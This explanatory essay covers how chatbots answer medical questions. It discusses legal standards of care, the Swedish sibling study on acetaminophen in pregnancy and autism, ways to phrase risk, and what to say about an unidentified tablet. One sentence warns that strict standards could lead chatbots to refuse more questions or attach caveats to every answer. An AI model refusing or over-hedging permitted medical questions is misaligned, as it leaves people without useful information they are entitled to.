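The law does not yet set a standard for how careful a chatbot's medical answer has to be. In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, and the FDA has not regulated general-purpose chatbots as devices. Malpractice standards don't apply to algorithms, and no court has yet defined what a reasonable AI system would do, according to *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, an April 2026 Petrie-Flom Center article by Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon. Lawsuits over chatbot advice may change that. California forbids AI systems to imply that they have a medical licence, but that law doesn't set a standard for the advice itself.

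Etkin and Joralemon propose applying the standard for doctors to chatbots. American doctors can't prescribe heroin, but they can counsel someone who uses it, and courts have held that they must warn patients about dangerous interactions. A chatbot would similarly explain interactions and overdose risks, refuse to help anyone obtain or make illegal drugs, and refer people to specialists. Disclaimers alone aren't enough, partly because few answers now include them. Etkin and Joralemon report that the share of AI medical answers with a disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

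Pharmacists may be a closer comparison than doctors, because they also answer questions about drugs from people they haven't examined. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy that knew about a customer's allergy had a duty to warn her or her doctor. In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a verdict against a pharmacy whose short list of side effects left out a serious one. If courts applied the same reasoning to chatbots, a chatbot that had been told a user was 30 weeks pregnant would have to take that into account, and a list of risks that looked complete would have to include the serious ones.

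Neither standard requires particular wording. A doctor can meet the standard of care with "yes, that's fine" or a table of figures, as long as the patient learns what matters. A strict standard could also make answers worse if companies responded by refusing more questions or adding a caveat to every answer.

### Is acetaminophen safe in pregnancy?

Acetaminophen, called paracetamol in most countries, is the usual drug for pain and fever in pregnancy. On 22 September 2025, President Donald Trump linked it to autism and told pregnant women to "fight like hell not to take it". The same day, the FDA began changing the drug's label and wrote to doctors in milder terms. The agency noted that many studies had found an association with autism but that "a causal relationship has not been established". It asked doctors to consider limiting the drug's use for routine low-grade fevers, but said acetaminophen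 was still the safest over-the-counter choice for pain and fever in pregnancy.

Medical bodies objected quickly. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine continued to recommend acetaminophen, partly because an untreated fever can itself harm a pregnancy. The European Medicines Agency kept its advice to use the drug when needed, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time. Britain's medicines regulator told women there was no evidence that acetaminophen causes autism.

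The largest study available at the time came from Sweden. Viktor Ahlqvist, Brian Lee and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in 2024, using records of nearly 2.5 million children born from 1995 to 2019. About 186,000 of them (7.5%) had mothers with recorded acetaminophen use during pregnancy. The table shows how many children had each diagnosis by age 10. The last two columns give hazard ratios, which are relative risks that also take account of when each diagnosis happened, with 95% confidence intervals:

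| Diagnosis | Not exposed | Exposed | All children, adjusted | Siblings compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 1.33% | 1.53% | 1.05 (1.02–1.08) | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| ADHD | 2.46% | 2.87% | 1.07 (1.05–1.10) | 0.98 (0.94–1.02) |
| Intellectual disability | 0.70% | 0.82% | 1.05 (1.00–1.10) | 1.01 (0.92–1.10) |

Before any adjustment, autism was about 15% more common among exposed children (1.53 ÷ 1.33). Adjusting for facts in the records, such as the mother's age and illnesses, cut the difference to 5%, and comparing siblings removed the rest.

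### Why comparing siblings changes the result

Women who take acetaminophen in pregnancy have more pain, infections and migraines than women who don't, and some of the genes that make these conditions more likely may also make autism more likely. Records capture these differences only partly.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that acetaminophen has no effect on autism. In 10,000 pregnancies, each family has a 3% chance of having an autistic child, and 60% of the mothers take the drug. In another 40,000, the chance is 1%, and 40% of the mothers take it.

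| | Exposed children | With autism | Unexposed children | With autism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families with a 3% chance | 6,000 | 180 | 4,000 | 120 |
| Families with a 1% chance | 16,000 | 160 | 24,000 | 240 |
| All families | 22,000 | 340 (1.55%) | 28,000 | 360 (1.29%) |

The drug has no effect on autism, but autism is 20% more common among exposed children because more of them come from families with a higher chance of it. Within each kind of family, exposed and unexposed children have equal rates. Siblings share a mother, much the same home and about half of their genes, so comparing an exposed sibling with an unexposed one avoids most of this problem.

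Sibling studies have weaknesses too. They can use only families in which the mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, so their estimates are less precise. Mistakes in the records also distort their results more. In surveys from several countries, about half of pregnant women report taking acetaminophen, far more than the 7.5% in the Swedish records. If half of the Swedish mothers really took it, about 46% of the children counted as unexposed were exposed. That could hide much of a real effect, although women with recorded use were probably the heavier users.

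Supporters of the warning relied on an August 2025 review in which 27 of 46 studies reported a link between acetaminophen and a developmental disorder. But if most of those studies failed to account for family differences, they could all be wrong in the same direction, and the number of studies would not correct for that. In January 2026, a review in *The Lancet Obstetrics, Gynaecology & Women's Health* gave priority to studies that compared siblings. Its pooled odds ratio for autism was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.03), which is close to a relative risk because autism is uncommon. It also found no clear link with ADHD or intellectual disability. This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't exclude a very small one, or one limited to women who take the drug for months.

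### Four ways to answer

The same evidence can support at least four short answers:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes, acetaminophen is safe in pregnancy if you follow the directions." |
| Comparison | "Acetaminophen is safer in pregnancy than the alternatives." |
| Figures | "In a large Swedish study, about 15 in 1,000 children whose mothers took acetaminophen in pregnancy had an autism diagnosis by age 10, compared with 13 in 1,000 whose mothers didn't. The difference disappeared when researchers compared siblings. This is good evidence against a large effect, but a very small one is possible." |
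| Verdict with figures | "Yes, you can take acetaminophen for pain or fever. Use the lowest dose that works, for as short a time as you can. Don't switch to ibuprofen after 20 weeks unless your doctor tells you to. If you've heard about autism: about 13 in 1,000 Swedish children have a diagnosis by age 10 when their mothers didn't take acetaminophen. Comparisons of siblings suggest that taking it adds fewer than 2 per 1,000, and perhaps none. Call your doctor or midwife about a high fever or a severe headache." |

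The judgements that follow are analysis. Nobody has tested these answers on readers.

The verdict is true in the regulators' sense, which is that the benefits outweigh the known risks, but it isn't proven in the sense of "no risk at all". It is short and easy to remember, and would serve most women well. But a woman who has just heard the president's warning would have two contradictory claims and no reason to believe the chatbot over him. She might also think "safe" covers daily use for months, for which there is less evidence.

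The comparison is true if the alternative is ibuprofen late in pregnancy. From about 20 weeks, ibuprofen and similar drugs can damage the baby's kidneys and reduce the fluid around it. But a woman with a mildly sore back could also try rest or a heat pack, and nobody has shown that acetaminophen is safer than those. The FDA made almost the same comparison on the day that Trump told women not to take the drug. Since the comparison is consistent with either taking acetaminophen or avoiding it, it isn't much help to a woman deciding which to do.

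The answer with figures is true, but a reader who stops after its first sentence will think that acetaminophen causes 2 extra cases of autism per 1,000 children. The figures also cover only autism. Someone who asked because of a headache and hadn't heard of the controversy would start to worry about it and would get no advice.

The figures also depend on the country. American health officials estimated in 2025 that about 32 in 1,000 eight-year-olds had autism, a higher rate than Sweden's partly because American services diagnose more cases. If the 5% increase in the adjusted Swedish results were a real effect of the drug, it would mean about 0.7 extra cases per 1,000 in Sweden and 1.6 in the United States. An AI system answering an American should ideally use the American baseline.

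The verdict with figures is probably the best of the four. A woman who remembers only the "yes" will still do the right thing in nearly every case, and one who wants to avoid even a 1 in 1,000 chance has the figures she needs to decide differently. The answer names ibuprofen because many people would take it instead. One drawback is that the answer is more than five times as long as the verdict alone. Another is that "fewer than 2 per 1,000" comes from the Swedish confidence interval, whose upper end was 1.8. If the records missed many users, the true limit is higher.

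This form works here because the possible extra risk is small enough that almost everyone who needs the drug would accept it. When some people would accept a risk and others wouldn't, the answer should start with the figures or a question instead of "yes".

The developers' rules don't settle the choice. "Yes, you can take acetaminophen" comes close to the definitive advice that OpenAI discourages, although it only repeats what most medical bodies tell pregnant women in general. Deferring to official bodies doesn't settle it either, because they disagreed in September 2025. A chatbot that followed each user's government would have given British and American women different answers on the same evidence. Askell and Carlsmith's rule would let Claude follow the evidence instead. That is the better policy if the model interprets the evidence well, but a model that wrongly overrules a regulator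 repeats the mistake to everyone who asks. The model can reduce that risk by telling users that the authorities disagree and why.

### A procedure for answering

The example suggests a procedure for questions of this kind:

1. Check for an emergency, or a firm reason why this person must not take the drug.
2. If a missing fact would change the answer, ask for it.
3. Choose the comparator from the things this person could actually do.
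4. Give the baseline risk, and the risk with the drug over the same period.
5. State how certain the evidence is, separately from the size of the risk.
6. Say what to do.

The first step matters even for a familiar drug like acetaminophen. A severe headache in the second half of pregnancy can be a symptom of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. "Yes, acetaminophen is safe" would be true but could delay treatment that the woman needs within hours. If she has already taken far more than the daily maximum, she needs urgent care for possible liver damage, regardless of the evidence on autism.

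Some people will leave without replying if a chatbot asks them a question, so it should ask only when the reply is reasonably likely to change its advice. It makes sense to ask a woman who wants to take ibuprofen how many weeks pregnant she is, since the advice changes at about 20 weeks. For acetaminophen, the advice is the same throughout pregnancy. Liver disease would change it, but few pregnant women have it, so the chatbot can mention it as an exception without asking everyone.

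The alternative to compare against depends on why the person is asking. For a high fever, the main alternative is leaving the fever untreated, which also has risks. For an aching back, it may be a heat pack, and for someone who has ibuprofen at hand, it is ibuprofen. A chatbot that doesn't know the reason can ask, or cover the two most likely cases in a sentence each.

An answer should state the size of a risk separately from how certain that size is, because wording like "may slightly increase the risk" blurs the two. "Fewer than 2 per 1,000, and perhaps none" makes both clear.

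The six steps give the order for working out the answer. The reply itself should usually start with the last step, what to do, because many people won't read further. Most replies don't need all six. Someone who asks whether they can take a single tablet for a headache may want one line, with the figures available if they ask.

### When nobody knows what the pill is

Someone finds a loose white tablet in a jacket and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take. The chatbot can't complete the second step of the procedure because it doesn't know what the tablet is, and the person may be unable to tell it. Without that fact, the chatbot can't state a risk or make a comparison.

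OpenAI covers a related case, in which a user sends a photograph of a blurry pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name of the drug. Both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it looks like ibuprofen break the rules. Asking works because the bottle has a label. A loose tablet may have an imprint, a code that identifies the product, but counterfeiters copy imprints. If q is the chance that the tablet is a fake, then

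risk = (1 − q) × risk from the real drug + q × risk from a fake

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real drug kills 1 in 100,000 people who take one tablet, a fake kills 1 in 100, and 1% of tablets like this one are fake. The risk is then about 11 in 100,000, and fakes account for 10 of those 11 deaths. A chatbot that recognised the imprint and quoted the figure for the real drug would understate the risk by a factor of 11, even if its identification was right 99% of the time.

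Nobody knows q for a particular tablet in a particular jacket, so a number would be a guess. A "safer than" answer doesn't work either, because one side of the comparison is unknown. The chatbot can give a verdict with much less information, because the person gains almost nothing by taking a tablet they can't identify, and even a small chance of serious harm outweighs that. It should tell them not to take the tablet and suggest showing it to a pharmacist. If they have already taken it, they should call a poison centre, or an ambulance if they are very drowsy or struggling to breathe.

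Someone who bought the tablet as a party drug and means to take it anyway needs a different answer. They do expect a benefit, so "don't take it" may not persuade them. The chatbot still can't give them a figure, but it can tell them how to find out more about the tablet and lower their risk of dying. They can test it for fentanyl, although a negative result doesn't prove it safe. They should also avoid taking it alone, and have someone nearby with naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.
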